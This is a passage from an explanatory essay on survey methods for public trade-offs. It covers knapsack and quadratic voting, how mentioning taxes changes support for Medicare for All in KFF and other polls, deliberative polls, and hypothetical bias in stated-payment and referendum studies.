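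Whether that is a bad result depends on what one counts. The playgrounds would have used the whole budget and satisfied 4 × 50 = 200 approvals, compared with 60 for the pool. If one instead adds up the money each voter sees spent on projects they approved, the pool is slightly better, at 60 × 90 = 5,400 against 50 × 100 = 5,000. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment by Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021) in which most people preferred the budget that funded the largest number of approved projects, so most people would probably choose the playgrounds.

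In knapsack voting, voters can choose any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget. In this town, the pool and one playground would together cost 115, which exceeds the budget, so nobody can vote for both.

Suppose 30 voters approved only the pool, 20 only the four playgrounds, 30 all five projects and 20 none. With a fixed budget, the 30 who approved all five have to choose among them, and the result depends on their choices.

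| How many of the 30 choose the playgrounds | Votes for the pool | Votes for each playground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 |

If more than 20 of them prefer the playgrounds, the town builds all four. The approval ballot recorded these people's positions, and the knapsack ballot records their priority but doesn't guarantee that the playgrounds will win.

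In 2019, Ashish Goel and colleagues argued for knapsack voting, proving that voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences if they judge a budget by adding up how far the funding for each item is from the amount they wanted. Approval voting lacks this protection because voters can tick an expensive project without giving up anything else. Goel and colleagues also examined votes from cities that had used their platform and concluded that knapsack voting works well in practice. But their proof depends on its assumption about how people judge a budget they didn't choose, and recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption.

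### Judging a budget that isn't one's own

Almost nobody gets exactly the budget they want, so a city that combines residents' ideal budgets needs to know which compromises they would mind least. Amster and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the example of a voter who would divide 100 among three items as 50, 30 and 20, but is offered three other budgets.

| Budget on offer | Sum of the gaps | Straight-line distance | Worst-funded item, as a share of its ideal |
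|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | 18 | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | 12.6 | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | 86% |

Three voters with the same ideal budget can choose three different compromises, depending on how they measure the gaps. Goel's proof uses the sum of the gaps, which is smallest for the top row (9 + 0 + 9 = 18), so a voter who thinks this way would choose that budget. The straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, penalises one large gap more than several small ones and slightly favours the middle row. A voter who cares most about whichever item falls furthest short of its ideal would pick the bottom row, where every item gets at least 86% of what the voter wanted.

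Amster and colleagues tested such measures in online polls in Israel. Each person stated an ideal budget and then chose between pairs of other budgets. In one set of polls, two of five common measures disagreed about each pair. Only 41.8% of participants gave ten answers that all fitted the same one of those two measures, and about half did so when one inconsistent answer was allowed. Because the researchers had picked the pairs to separate the measures as sharply as possible, the measures would fit ordinary choices better.

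When one budget was at least as close to a person's ideal on every item and closer on some, 79 of 87 participants chose it at least nine times out of ten, so the answers were far from random. People disagreed with the standard measures mainly when they had to weigh a gap in one item against a gap in another. The sum of the gaps counts a shortfall the same as an equal excess, and a gap in one item the same as an equal gap in another. Fewer than 10% of participants consistently did both. Someone whose ideal gives health care 40 may be much more upset by 35 than by 45, or may not care at all about a gap of 5 in the parks budget.

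For most voters, then, the mathematical guarantee behind knapsack voting doesn't strictly hold, so in practice a list of ideal budgets is not enough to find the fairest compromise. These voters may still vote honestly, since few people are likely to work out how a false ballot would help them.

Simple ways of combining people's ideal budgets also have faults. If three residents want schools to get 30, 30 and 60, the average is 40, but the third can raise it to 50 by asking for 90. The median, or middle value, stays at 30 whatever the third resident asks for, but the medians for each item may not add up to the budget. If three people want to split 100 across three items as 50, 30 and 20, as 20, 50 and 30, and as 30, 20 and 50, the median for every item is 30, and somebody has to decide how to spend the remaining 10.

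### Buying votes with credits

Quadratic voting limits how strongly people can express themselves by giving them a fixed number of credits to spend on votes. Casting several votes on an issue uses the square of that number in credits, so each extra vote takes more credits than the one before. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten gave American respondents 100 credits to spend for or against ten policy proposals.

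| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Someone could cast three votes on each of the ten issues for 90 credits, eight on one issue and six on another for 100, or ten on a single issue, also for 100.

Charging *n*² credits for *n* votes is meant to make people vote in proportion to how much they care about each issue. Suppose each vote on an issue is worth *v* to a person, and each credit is worth *c* because it could buy votes on something else. Casting *n* votes then gives a net benefit of *vn* − *cn*², which is largest when *n* = *v*/(2*c*). A person who cares twice as much about abortion as about the minimum wage will therefore cast twice as many votes on it. If every vote cost one credit, the same person would do best to spend all 100 credits on abortion,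 and the answers would show only which issue mattered most to them.

Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned people to quadratic voting, an ordinary scale of support and opposition, or the same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them. They then had chances to act on their views, for instance by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The scale alone was reasonably good at identifying who would act. Asking about importance helped somewhat, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. Quadratic voting was also better at separating people who stood to gain from a policy from those it would not affect.

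This is partly because an ordinary scale lets people claim to care strongly about everything. A loyal Democrat may report strong support for abortion rights because that is what Democrats believe, and so give the same answer as someone who would march for them. When both have a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes, the loyal Democrat may prefer to spend the credits on other issues.

The credits are not public money, however, so a respondent can buy votes for both better schools and lower taxes without having to reconcile the two. Quadratic voting is therefore good evidence of how much people care about one issue compared with another, but not of whether they would accept what a policy costs. It also doesn't show who cares more overall, because everyone has 100 credits, including people with little interest in any of the ten proposals.

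### The effort of answering

All these formats demand more of respondents than a cost-free question does. Hansen's swaps are each quick to consider, but there are 12. The tax-summary experiment asks people to compare two lists that differ in three or four lines. Filling in a federal budget means reading 32 descriptions and judging whether a few billion dollars is a lot for each. In quadratic voting, people have to keep track of a price that changes with every vote. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that people who find this too demanding may take shortcuts that make their answers worse than those they would give on a simple scale.

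Inattention is common even in short exercises. Amster and colleagues checked for it by including pairs in which one of the two budgets was the participant's own ideal. They discarded the responses that failed, more than a third of the total, so their results describe people who were paying attention. Most people do not take part when they are not paid. Between 0.23% and 2.28% of residents took part in the budgeting process in Chicago's wards, although it drew a larger proportion of people from marginalised groups than local elections did.

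Kale and colleagues designed a tool that might make the work easier. Residents first rank projects by importance, then divide $1 million among them by dragging bars on a chart, without seeing what the projects cost. The costs then appear on the same chart, and residents can revise their answers. Comparing a person's two charts would show how the costs changed that person's answers, which a split-sample experiment can't do. So far the researchers have shown the tool to 13 experts in interviews but have not tested it with voters.

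People who find the task hard also tend towards round numbers and equal shares. In the Israeli polls, the most common ideal budget for three items was 40, 30 and 30. For four items it was 25 each, and for five many people gave 20 to each. Someone who divides money equally will give schools a quarter of the budget on a list of four services and a fifth on a list of five, so a city that split "parks and libraries" into two lines could lower the share people give to schools without anyone changing their mind about schools.

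## Why support falls when a cost is named

When support falls after a question names a cost, the trade-off question gives the better-informed answer if people had not realised that the policy would cost them anything. If they already knew and the question only made the policy sound worse, the cost-free answer may be closer to their real view. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of what people knew beforehand and how they respond when a question also names a benefit.

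### Five explanations

In his post on Econlib, Caplan distinguished between an information effect, where people learn something new from a question, and a question-wording effect, where the phrasing makes a fact they already know sound better or worse. As an example of a wording effect, he expected that asking about legal abortion right after stating that abortion stops a beating heart would increase opposition without teaching anybody anything. His example of an information effect was a Gallup question on raising the minimum wage "if it resulted in fewer jobs available to low paid workers". Support fell sharply, and Caplan thought the job losses were news to many people, as they had been to him before he studied economics. He thought the effect of mentioning taxes was mostly a matter of wording, because he doubted that many people think public spending is free.

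Another possibility, suggested by one of Caplan's readers, is that people know about the taxes but prefer not to think of them, because that would spoil the pleasure of supporting a good cause. People may also fill in details that a question leaves out and picture a worse policy than the pollster meant. Or they may have assumed that someone else would pay.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
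|---|---|
| The cost is news | Support falls mainly among people who did not know the cost, and most among those who were furthest off |
| People know the cost but don't have it in mind | A plain reminder lowers support, even among well-informed people |
| The cost works as an argument against the policy | Support falls even among people who had already considered the cost, and an argument in favour raises it again |
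| People infer a worse policy than the question meant | Support recovers when the question supplies the missing details |
| People did not expect to pay themselves | Support falls among those who would pay, and holds up when the tax falls on others |

More than one of these explanations can be true, since respondents differ. Zacher's experiment, in which majorities accepted taxes on millionaires but not taxes on everyone, is good evidence that some people had not expected to pay. It is weak evidence about the other four explanations, because a tax on someone else is also a weaker argument against a programme.

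### What people already expected to pay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Medicare for All would cover every American under a single government plan. The proposal is a good case for comparing the explanations because pollsters have asked about it with many different costs and benefits, and have also asked what people expect it to do.

In January 2019, KFF, a nonprofit health policy organisation, surveyed 1,190 adults by telephone and found that 56% favoured a national health plan (Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie 2019, *KFF Health Tracking Poll*). The interviewers also asked whether people would favour the plan if they heard that it would have various effects. The answers are in KFF's *Public Opinion on Single-Payer, National Health Plans, and Expanding Access to Medicare*.

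| What people heard about the plan | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| It would make health insurance a right for all Americans | 71% | 27% |
| It would end premiums and reduce out-of-pocket costs for most people | 67% | 30% |
| No argument | 56% | 42% |
| It would eliminate private health insurance companies | 37% | 58% |
| Most Americans would pay more in taxes | 37% | 60% |
| It would threaten the current Medicare programme | 32% | 60% |
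| Some people would wait longer for some tests and treatments | 26% | 70% |

Mentioning the tax reduced support by 19 points, yet 77% of people in the same poll already expected that they and their families would have to pay more in taxes under such a plan. For new information to explain the whole fall, 19 of the 23 people in every 100 who did not expect this would have to be supporters who changed sides when they heard about the tax. People seldom react so uniformly. In a later KFF poll on health insurance tax credits, only about a quarter of supporters changed sides after hearing about a cost. At that rate, new information would explain a fall of at most 6 points here.

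More recent figures make it more plausible that the mention of taxes tells some people something new. KFF's *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All and Other National Health Plan* (2026) reports that 66% favoured the plan in September 2026, the highest share since KFF began asking. Support fell to about one third when people heard that the plan could raise taxes, a larger drop than in 2019. This time 61% of the public expected to pay more tax, but only 48% of the plan's supporters did. Supporters who expected a higher tax therefore made up about 32% of the public (0.48 × 66), almost the same as the share who still favoured the plan after hearing about taxes.

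This is the result we would see if every supporter who had not expected the tax switched to opposing it and the other supporters did not. The match may be a coincidence, and the two polls are hard to compare. In 2026, people could also answer that their taxes would stay "about the same", and some who weren't sure may have chosen that. But the 2026 figures suggest that many supporters had not expected that they would have to pay, even if they knew that somebody would.

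The follow-up questions also make opinion look easier to change than it is outside a survey. Democratic presidential candidates argued about Medicare for All and its taxes throughout 2019. KFF (2020) found that in January 2020, 83% of the public thought the plan would raise taxes for most people and 56% favoured it, the same share as a year earlier. Yet a third of supporters had stopped favouring the plan after one sentence from an interviewer. During the campaign, people heard about the tax along with the reasons for it, and many had heard both before.

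### Filling in the missing details

People told that "most Americans would pay more in taxes" will understand the plan differently depending on whether they expect premiums to continue. In the January 2020 poll, 61% thought people would still pay deductibles (the part of a medical bill a patient pays before insurance starts) and co-pays, and 44% thought individuals and employers would still pay premiums. Senator Bernie Sanders, the plan's best-known advocate, proposed replacing those charges with taxes. Anyone who believed the charges would remain would see the tax as an extra cost.

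Many people also misunderstood what Medicare for All would do to private insurance. In 2026, 57% of adults with private insurance thought they would probably be able to keep it, although most versions of the plan would replace it. The elimination of private insurers was therefore news to many people, more so than the tax. Telling respondents about it reduced support to 37% in the January 2019 poll.

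But much of that fall seems to have come from what people assumed would follow. In November 2019, KFF described a plan that would eliminate private insurance but allow people to choose their doctors, hospitals and other providers. Support was 54%, compared with 53% for the plan without that description (KFF, 2019). People were probably afraid of losing their doctors, because the promise about doctors would not have helped so much if they had been attached to their insurance companies as such. The result also fits the explanation that costs work as arguments, since free choice of doctor is attractive and could have outweighed a real dislike of losing one's insurer.

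### Taxes and savings in one question

A hypothetical family pays $5,000 a year in premiums and $1,500 in deductibles and other charges. Under a single government plan, it would save that $6,500 but pay $5,500 more in tax, leaving it $1,000 a year better off. A survey question could accurately mention only the tax or only the savings, but the family would then wrongly appear to lose $5,500 or gain $6,500.

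KFF described the plan's costs and benefits together in its November 2019 poll of 1,205 adults. Before hearing either of two descriptions, 53% supported the plan. When told it would raise taxes on many employers and some individuals but end premiums and deductibles for everyone, 48% were in favour and 48% opposed. When told it would raise the taxes "that you personally pay" but lower their overall health costs, 47% were in favour and 48% opposed. Support fell by 5 and 6 points, compared with 19 points in January.

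Naming the respondent as the taxpayer made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that people withdrew their support because they had expected others to pay. However, the two wordings also offered different savings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who pays as well as Zacher's bundles do.

The fall in support is odd, because someone who believed the second description would expect to be financially better off and should like the plan more than someone who knew nothing about its cost. Many people evidently did not believe it. When asked about a plan that would end premiums, deductibles and most other charges but raise taxes on many employers and some individuals, 34% thought they would be worse off and 22% better off. People may also dislike a tax more than a premium of the same size, as Clarke and Fox's respondents disliked a payment more than an equivalent tax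 break.

A poll six years later found an even smaller effect. In November 2025, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked 1,207 likely voters about a national insurance programme that would cover everyone and replace most private plans, and 65% supported it. After the same people read that the programme would replace premiums with higher taxes, guarantee coverage and eliminate most out-of-pocket costs, support was 63%. It fell to 58% after they read arguments from both sides, including the claim that the programme would give the government too much control over health care.

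| Poll | Support at first | What people then heard | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 2019 | 56% | Higher taxes for most people | 37% |
| KFF, November 2019 | 53% | Higher taxes for employers and some individuals, no premiums or deductibles | 48% |
| KFF, November 2019 | 53% | Higher taxes for you, lower overall costs | 47% |
| Data for Progress, November 2025 | 65% | Taxes replace premiums, coverage guaranteed, most private insurance ends | 63% |
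| Data for Progress, November 2025 | 65% | The above, then arguments from both sides | 58% |

The Data for Progress figures may overstate support for the plan. The release names National Nurses United, a union that campaigns for Medicare for All. Respondents had also given an answer minutes earlier, and some will have stuck to it to be consistent. Total support was stable, but support among independents fell from 71% to 64% after the description of taxes and savings. The wording "replace premiums with higher taxes" also favored the plan by presenting the tax as a substitute for premiums, whereas KFF's January wording presented it as an addition. However, substitution more accurately describes what the plan's supporters propose.

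Mentioning taxes in the original question can have little effect on support, even if the question mentions no savings. KFF's *Tracking Public Opinion on National Health Plan*, which collects wordings from several pollsters, includes a CNN question from a few weeks after the January 2019 poll. It asked whether the government should provide national health insurance for all Americans, "even if this would require higher taxes", and 54% said it should. That is 2 points below KFF's cost-free result and 17 points above its result with a tax. In February 2019, Fox News asked about a programme "paid for through taxes", and opinion split 47% to 47%.

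The comparison is rough because the pollsters differ and described the programmes differently. But a cost named after someone has given an opinion probably sounds like a reason to change it. Respondents may take it as a hint that their first answer was careless. "Even if" may have the opposite effect, because it presents the cost as something that a supporter has already accepted.

Other words in a question can affect support more than a mention of tax. In a 2017 Politico/Harvard poll, 45% favoured replacing the current system with a "single-payer system", in which everyone would get insurance from one national government plan, while 66% favoured a "taxpayer-funded national plan like Medicare", even though that version mentioned taxpayers. A year later, the same pollsters asked about "one government insurance plan like Medicare that is financed by taxpayers", and only 46% were in favour.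 Support on this subject is clearly sensitive to small changes, partly because many people have no settled view. When Gallup let respondents say they didn't know enough to have an opinion, in November 2017, 61% did so.

### A test of three wordings

In June 2026, the Searchlight Institute, a centrist think tank, tested three descriptions of a government health plan on separate groups of likely voters. *A new wording test on ‘Medicare for All’*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reported the results.

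| How people would get coverage | How the plan would be funded | Net support |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | Not mentioned | +33 |
| People could choose to join | Partly by monthly payments from those enrolled | +28 |
| A single plan replaces private and employer insurance | Higher federal taxes | +11 |

The tax may account for much or hardly any of the 22-point difference between the first and last rows, because the last version also takes away people's existing insurance. That change alone reduced support by 19 points in KFF's poll of January 2019. In the Searchlight poll itself, 70% said they would keep their current plan if joining a Medicare-like one meant giving it up.

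The 5-point gap between the first two versions is just as hard to interpret. Optional plans are usually more popular than compulsory ones. In January 2019, 74% favoured an optional programme similar to Medicare, compared with 56% for Medicare for All. Without the monthly payments, the voluntary version might therefore have done better than the automatic one, so the payments may have reduced its support by considerably more than 5 points.

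A better design would vary each feature separately. Enrolment can be automatic or optional, private insurance can stay or go, and the question can mention a tax or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Two of these make no sense, because a plan can hardly be optional if nobody can keep private insurance, so six remain. If 250 people answered each one, 750 would read a question that mentions a tax and 750 would read one that doesn't, with the other features divided equally between the two groups. A difference in support of more than about 5 points between the groups would be unlikely to be due to chance, and it would be the effect of mentioning the tax alone.

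According to Zeteo's *‘A First-of-Its-Kind’ Poll About Medicare for All*, Searchlight invited a Zeteo journalist who supports Medicare for All, and who had mocked one of its earlier polls, to help write the questions. Other pollsters could do the same. Writing questions with someone who disagrees about the policy makes it harder for either side to slip in a slanted description, though it doesn't ensure that the descriptions are comparable with one another.

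### Costs and benefits that pull in opposite directions

If naming a cost works as an argument against a policy, naming a benefit should raise support. KFF tested this in June 2025 by asking about tax credits that made insurance cheaper for people who buy their own coverage under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. Congress had made the credits more generous in 2021, and the increase was due to expire at the end of 2025. KFF (2025) found that 77% of 1,321 adults wanted to extend the increase and 22% wanted to let it expire.

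Interviewers then told supporters that an extension would require significant federal spending and increase the deficit, and support fell to 58%. When they told opponents that letting the credits expire would make insurance unaffordable for many people and leave about 4 million more uninsured, support rose to 84%.

The argument about lost insurance was, if anything, more persuasive than the argument about cost. In every 100 people, 7 of the 22 opponents changed sides after hearing about lost insurance, or about 32%, compared with 19 of the 77 supporters who heard about the cost, or about 25%. The 19-point fall in support was larger than the 7-point rise because far more people heard about the cost.

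The design also determined the direction of each change, because supporters heard only an argument against the credits and opponents heard only an argument for them. If both changes happened together, support would be about 77 − 19 + 7 = 65%. That is a crude estimate, because in a public debate supporters would also hear the case for the credits again, and some who had changed their minds would change back. Congress let the credits expire, and KFF found that two thirds of the public thought this was wrong. KFF's question was different, but its result is closer to 65% than to either 58% or 84%.

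The same pattern appears when a policy saves money. KFF's *Clues From Polling About How Opinion Might Change* describes a poll on requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. About 68% initially supported the idea. After supporters heard that most adults on Medicaid already work and might lose coverage because of the paperwork, 64% of the public opposed it. After opponents heard that the savings could help pay for the care of poor children and disabled people, support rose to 79%. The policy involved no new tax, yet opinion swung by more than it did on the tax credits. So when support falls sharply after people hear about a tax, they are not necessarily reacting to taxes in particular.

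KFF's president, Drew Altman, explains in the same article that KFF's questions are meant to simulate a political debate, and that the arguments "may not be wholly factual". This is a sensible way to find out which messages would be effective in a campaign, but it makes the results a poor guide to what informed people would think. The claims that Medicare for All would threaten the current Medicare programme or delay treatment are its opponents' predictions, and people who change their minds after hearing them have not necessarily learned anything true.

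### Telling people what schools already cost

The clearest evidence that some people lack information comes from an experiment on school spending, which Americans tend to underestimate. In *Sticker Shock* (2016), the education researchers Beth Schueler and Martin West used a nationally representative 2012 survey of about 3,000 people. A randomly chosen group learned what their local school district spent per pupil before saying whether spending should rise. This information reduced support for an increase by 22 points on average. Telling people their state's average teacher salary also reduced support for higher salaries.

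No tax appeared in these questions, and the information was about the current budget, not the cost of an increase. The effect therefore can't have come from telling people that they would have to pay. It was larger among people whose guesses had been further below the real figure, which only the news explanation predicts. Someone who thinks that a school spends $4,000 per pupil and learns that it spends $12,000 has a good reason to reconsider whether spending is too low.

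The figure may also have lowered support because it sounds large. Most people don't know what a well-run school costs, so they can't tell whether $12,000 is generous. Schueler and West concluded that information explained at least part of the change, which leaves open the possibility that the mere mention of money also contributed.

Information about benefits, by contrast, raises support. Common Dreams' *Americans More Supportive of Higher Taxes* describes an experiment by Japanese researchers with participants in the United States. A treatment group read passages about the universal benefits of public roads, transport, rubbish collection and sewers. Nearly 64% of that group then supported a 1% tax rise for everyone, compared with 52.5% of the control group.

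The passages gave people a reason to accept the tax but did not hide it, since the question included it for both groups. Nearly all readers would have known that the government provides roads and sewers, so the passages probably worked by reminding them of these benefits. Because the researchers wrote the passages to highlight those benefits, the 64% is no more neutral than a figure obtained after a passage on government waste would be. Together, the two experiments suggest that a public better informed about both costs and services might want either more spending or less.

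### General reminders and specific choices

It should be easy to remind people of costs they know about but overlook. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001) tested this in a January 1996 survey of 1,160 randomly selected Illinois adults, soon after President Clinton's health reform failed. They named seven goals for a health plan: covering everyone, losing no jobs, giving everyone the same quality of care, avoiding bigger government, avoiding higher taxes or premiums, letting people choose their doctors, and having employers pay. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how fully a plan had to achieve each goal to be acceptable.

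The average was 7.4, and the most common answer was 10. Most people wanted nearly everything, even though the goals conflict. Better-educated people and those who knew more about politics asked for less. The gap between the most and the least educated and knowledgeable was about 1.35 points.

Kuklinski and colleagues then tried several ways of getting people to moderate their demands:

- They told a random fifth of the sample that government decisions almost always require "giving up one thing to obtain something else". This had no detectable effect.
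- They asked some people to take their time, and others to imagine themselves as a responsible public official. Neither request had an effect alone.
- People who received both the reminder and the request to think like an official lowered their demands by about 0.8 points on average.

A general reminder was therefore not enough, which counts against the idea that people only need prompting. But the sentence mentioned neither health care nor taxes, so people had to work out for themselves what they would give up, and apparently did so only when they also had a reason to make the effort. Reminders that name a tax do somewhat better, as the German experiment found for redistribution, but most of their effects are also modest.

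The researchers got a much clearer response when they asked about specific conflicts. They told people that, according to experts, the country could not both provide health coverage for everyone and keep taxes down. People could choose coverage, choose low taxes, accept some of both, or disagree with the experts and insist on having both. A similar question set employer-paid insurance against jobs. Across the two questions, 57% accepted both trade-offs, 27% rejected one and 16% rejected both. Education and political knowledge no longer made a difference, and neither did the request to be responsible. Liberals tended to choose the liberal goals and conservatives the conservative ones, so people were not choosing at random.

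This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can make trade-offs when a question sets them out, but it doesn't prove that they had thought of the conflict and accepted it. The questions attributed each conflict to experts, and some respondents may have deferred to them. The measure also changed from rating each goal to choosing among four options, so the results can't show exactly how much the specific wording helped. The fourth option was valuable because it let people reject the premise. Without it, the 43% who rejected at least one trade-off would have had to pick a side or refuse to answer.

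### A weekend in Texas

Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people time to weigh a cost against a benefit, ask questions and hear replies, which ordinary surveys seldom do. A deliberative poll starts with an ordinary survey of a random sample. Some of the respondents then spend a weekend reading balanced briefing materials, discussing them in small groups and questioning experts with competing views, before answering the same questions again.

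Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas used deliberative polls to decide how to meet future demand. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more on their monthly bill for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% after they heard far more about the cost than a survey question could include. In contrast, support fell when Stokes and Warshaw added a price to a question about renewable energy.

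In the first three polls, about two thirds of participants initially chose renewable energy as the best way to meet demand. By the end of the weekend, about a third or fewer did, and many now preferred saving energy to producing more. Participants had become more favourable to paying for renewables but gave them lower priority. A trade-off question about only one of these changes would have given a misleading account of what they had learned.

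Information may not have been the only cause. Kuklinski and colleagues point out that bringing people a long way to a meeting, putting them up in a hotel and giving them name tags makes them feel that they have a job to do. That would fit their own finding that information worked better when people took the task seriously. Those who accept such an invitation may also be unusually interested in the subject. Nobody at the meeting had to pay a higher bill, although companies acted on the results and Texas later built a great deal of wind power.

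### Correcting an answer or pushing it

The evidence points to several explanations. Some people learn something new, as with school budgets. Some are swayed by an argument, as with the tax credits and the work requirements, and some imagine a worse policy than anyone proposed. Simply reminding people of a cost lowers support the least. For Medicare for All, most of the drop seems to come from naming the tax without the premiums it would replace, since stating both removed most of the drop.

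A trade-off question therefore corrects an answer when it gives people a true, relevant fact they didn't know, and biases it when it gives them only the facts that favour one side. One sentence can do both. "Most Americans would pay more in taxes" corrects the minority who thought they would pay nothing, but misleads everyone who doesn't know that their insurance premiums would end. A cost-free question can also bias answers, but toward support.

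Another of Caplan's readers asked whether support would return to its original level if the pollster repeated the cost-free question a week later. That would be one way to tell the explanations apart, because a fact that people have learned should still affect their answers, while the effect of an argument or a reminder should fade. None of the Medicare for All polls included a second interview like this.

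A balanced question has to state what the same people would gain and lose, preferably in the same unit. For a government health plan, that might read: "A household like yours would pay about $5,500 a year more in tax and about $6,500 a year less in premiums and medical bills. You could keep your doctor but not your current insurance." (The figures are the invented family's.) This wording tells people who would pay, how much, and what they would gain and give up, so they have much less to imagine. Experts disagree about delays in treatment, so a pollster who includes them should not present them as fact, but should say who predicts them and what the other side replies.

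The average household is better off in this example, but some households would not be, and "a household like yours" is accurate only if the pollster knows the respondent's income. Putting the gain after the loss may favour the plan, so pollsters should randomise the order. Respondents also need to be able to say that they don't know or don't believe the figures, as Gallup's and Kuklinski's respondents could.

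The simplest protection against slanted wording is to ask the question in more than one way. A pollster can divide the sample into four groups, who read about neither the cost nor the benefit, the cost alone, the benefit alone, or both. If support in these groups is 56%, 37%, 67% and 48%, readers can see that opinion depends heavily on what people are told, and that support among those told both need not be halfway between the levels for cost alone and benefit alone. Readers could not see this from a single headline figure.

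## Comparing survey answers with votes and payments

To learn which wording comes closest to what people would do if the choice were real, researchers have to compare survey answers with what people pay or how they vote. A public vote on a measure with a stated tax is especially informative because it is a trade-off question with consequences. If the measure passes, everyone pays the tax, including those who voted no.

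### Stated and actual payments

The simplest way to measure hypothetical bias is to make the same offer to two random groups and collect money from only one of them. If the group that doesn't have to pay says it would pay $30 on average, and the group that does have to pay gives $10, the ratio of stated to actual payment is 3.

In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. Four years later, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that each used the same method to elicit stated and real payments. The average ratio of stated to real payments was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35, because a few studies found very high ratios. The typical study therefore found that people overstated their payments by about a third. The bias tended to be smaller when people chose between options than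 when they named an amount.

Comparisons with everyday behaviour give a different result. *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation* (Zawojska and Czajkowski, 2015) describes a 1996 review of 83 studies that checked survey values against what people did, such as how much they spent on travelling to a forest. On average, the survey values were 11% lower than those based on behaviour. But travel costs measure only what a place is worth to its visitors, not what people would pay to protect a coast they will never see, which is where critics of contingent valuation expect the largest errors.

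Real payments can also mislead. Suppose a fundraiser asks a woman whether she would give $50 towards a new park. If she wants the park, it makes sense for her to say yes so that the campaign goes ahead, and then let other people pay. Her answer overstates her donation, which in turn understates what the park is worth to her. Zawojska and Czajkowski point out that people surveyed about ordinary products can have an incentive to either understate or overstate their demand. Shoppers who suspect that a company will use the survey to set its price have a reason to name a low figure, while those who want the product to be sold have a reason to say they would buy it.

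These arguments are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. If one argument explains answers that are too high and another explains answers that are too low, almost any result will fit the theory.

### Voting on a ticket stub

Votes avoid the problem with donations, because nobody can leave others to pay. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, compare several experiments in which small groups voted on whether every member should buy something. In one, Craig Landry and John List recruited visitors to a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. If a majority voted yes, every member of the group paid $5 or $10, depending on the version, and received a ticket stub from a famous football game.

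Some groups knew that their vote would count, others that a coin toss would decide whether it counted, and the rest that no money would change hands. Richard Carson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a baseball ticket stub. The table shows the share who voted yes in each sample of 52 to 96 people.

| Experiment and price | Vote counts | 50% chance that it counts | Purely hypothetical vote |
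|---|---|---|---|
| Football stub, $5 | 33% | 32% | 84% |
| Football stub, $10 | 19% | 20% | 75% |
| Baseball stub, $10 | 46% | 48% | 60% |

People voted similarly whether they had an even chance of paying or were certain to pay. When there was no chance of paying, far more of them voted yes, and the price had less effect on their votes. Doubling the price of the football stub cut support by more than 40% in the real vote but by only about 10% in the hypothetical one. A similar effect may help explain why support for a climate fee fell so little between $1 and $100 a month.

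Carson and Theodore Groves have a theory that accounts for these results. People have a reason to answer a survey truthfully if they care about the outcome and think their answers might influence it. Economists call such a survey consequential. Truthful answers also depend on the authority being able to make everybody pay, and on the question being a single yes-or-no choice. With three options, people may abandon their favourite because they think it has no chance, as voters do in elections. With several questions in a row, they may treat the first price as an opening bid.

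Other experiments mostly support the theory. Christian Vossler and Mary Evans asked students to vote on paying for recycling containers in classrooms. Students who knew that the vote was hypothetical were willing to pay about twice as much as those whose vote was binding. Students told that the organisers would treat their votes as advice answered much like those in the binding vote.

There is at least one exception, a 1998 experiment by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor. A 25% or 50% chance that the vote would count lowered support, but only a higher chance lowered it to the level of a real vote. Few people who answer an ordinary opinion poll are likely to think it has that much influence.

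### Three towns that voted

Laboratory votes involve a few dollars and a trivial good, so a stronger test is to survey people about a real proposal and compare their answers with the result of a binding vote on it.

Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, compared survey answers with votes in Corvallis, Oregon, where the city wanted to raise property taxes to improve its riverfront. They asked people how they would vote in the coming referendum and kept only respondents they could verify had voted. The survey matched the result, and so did the estimate of what people were willing to pay. The referendum was probably the one in November 1998, when a riverbank measure passed by 8,917 votes to 6,892, or 56.4% (Benton County, 1998), but the abstract does not give the date.

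*Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compares survey answers with votes on a proposed public water supply in the village of North Scituate, Rhode Island. The survey went out before a referendum was scheduled, because a committee needed to know whether one was worth holding. Each household considered one price. At $250 a quarter, which turned out to be the estimated cost, 48.4% said yes in the survey and 45.7% voted yes in the later referendum.

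A difference of less than 3 points on a bill of $1,000 a year is impressive, but the test was not very sensitive. Poe and Vossler report a p-value of 0.69 for the difference, which implies a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The study therefore rules out the threefold exaggeration found in some experiments, but not a moderate bias.

The third town, Middleborough in Massachusetts, voted in November 2010 on a property tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and protecting its water supply. The increase would cost a typical respondent about $21 a year. Before the vote, Vossler and Watson mailed surveys to 2,000 registered voters for *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid stirring up opposition, and only 6% of those surveyed before any press coverage knew about the vote. The survey also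 asked how much respondents thought officials would take its results into account.

| Group | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| Survey, all respondents | 50.7% |
| Survey, those who thought it might have some influence | 57.4% |
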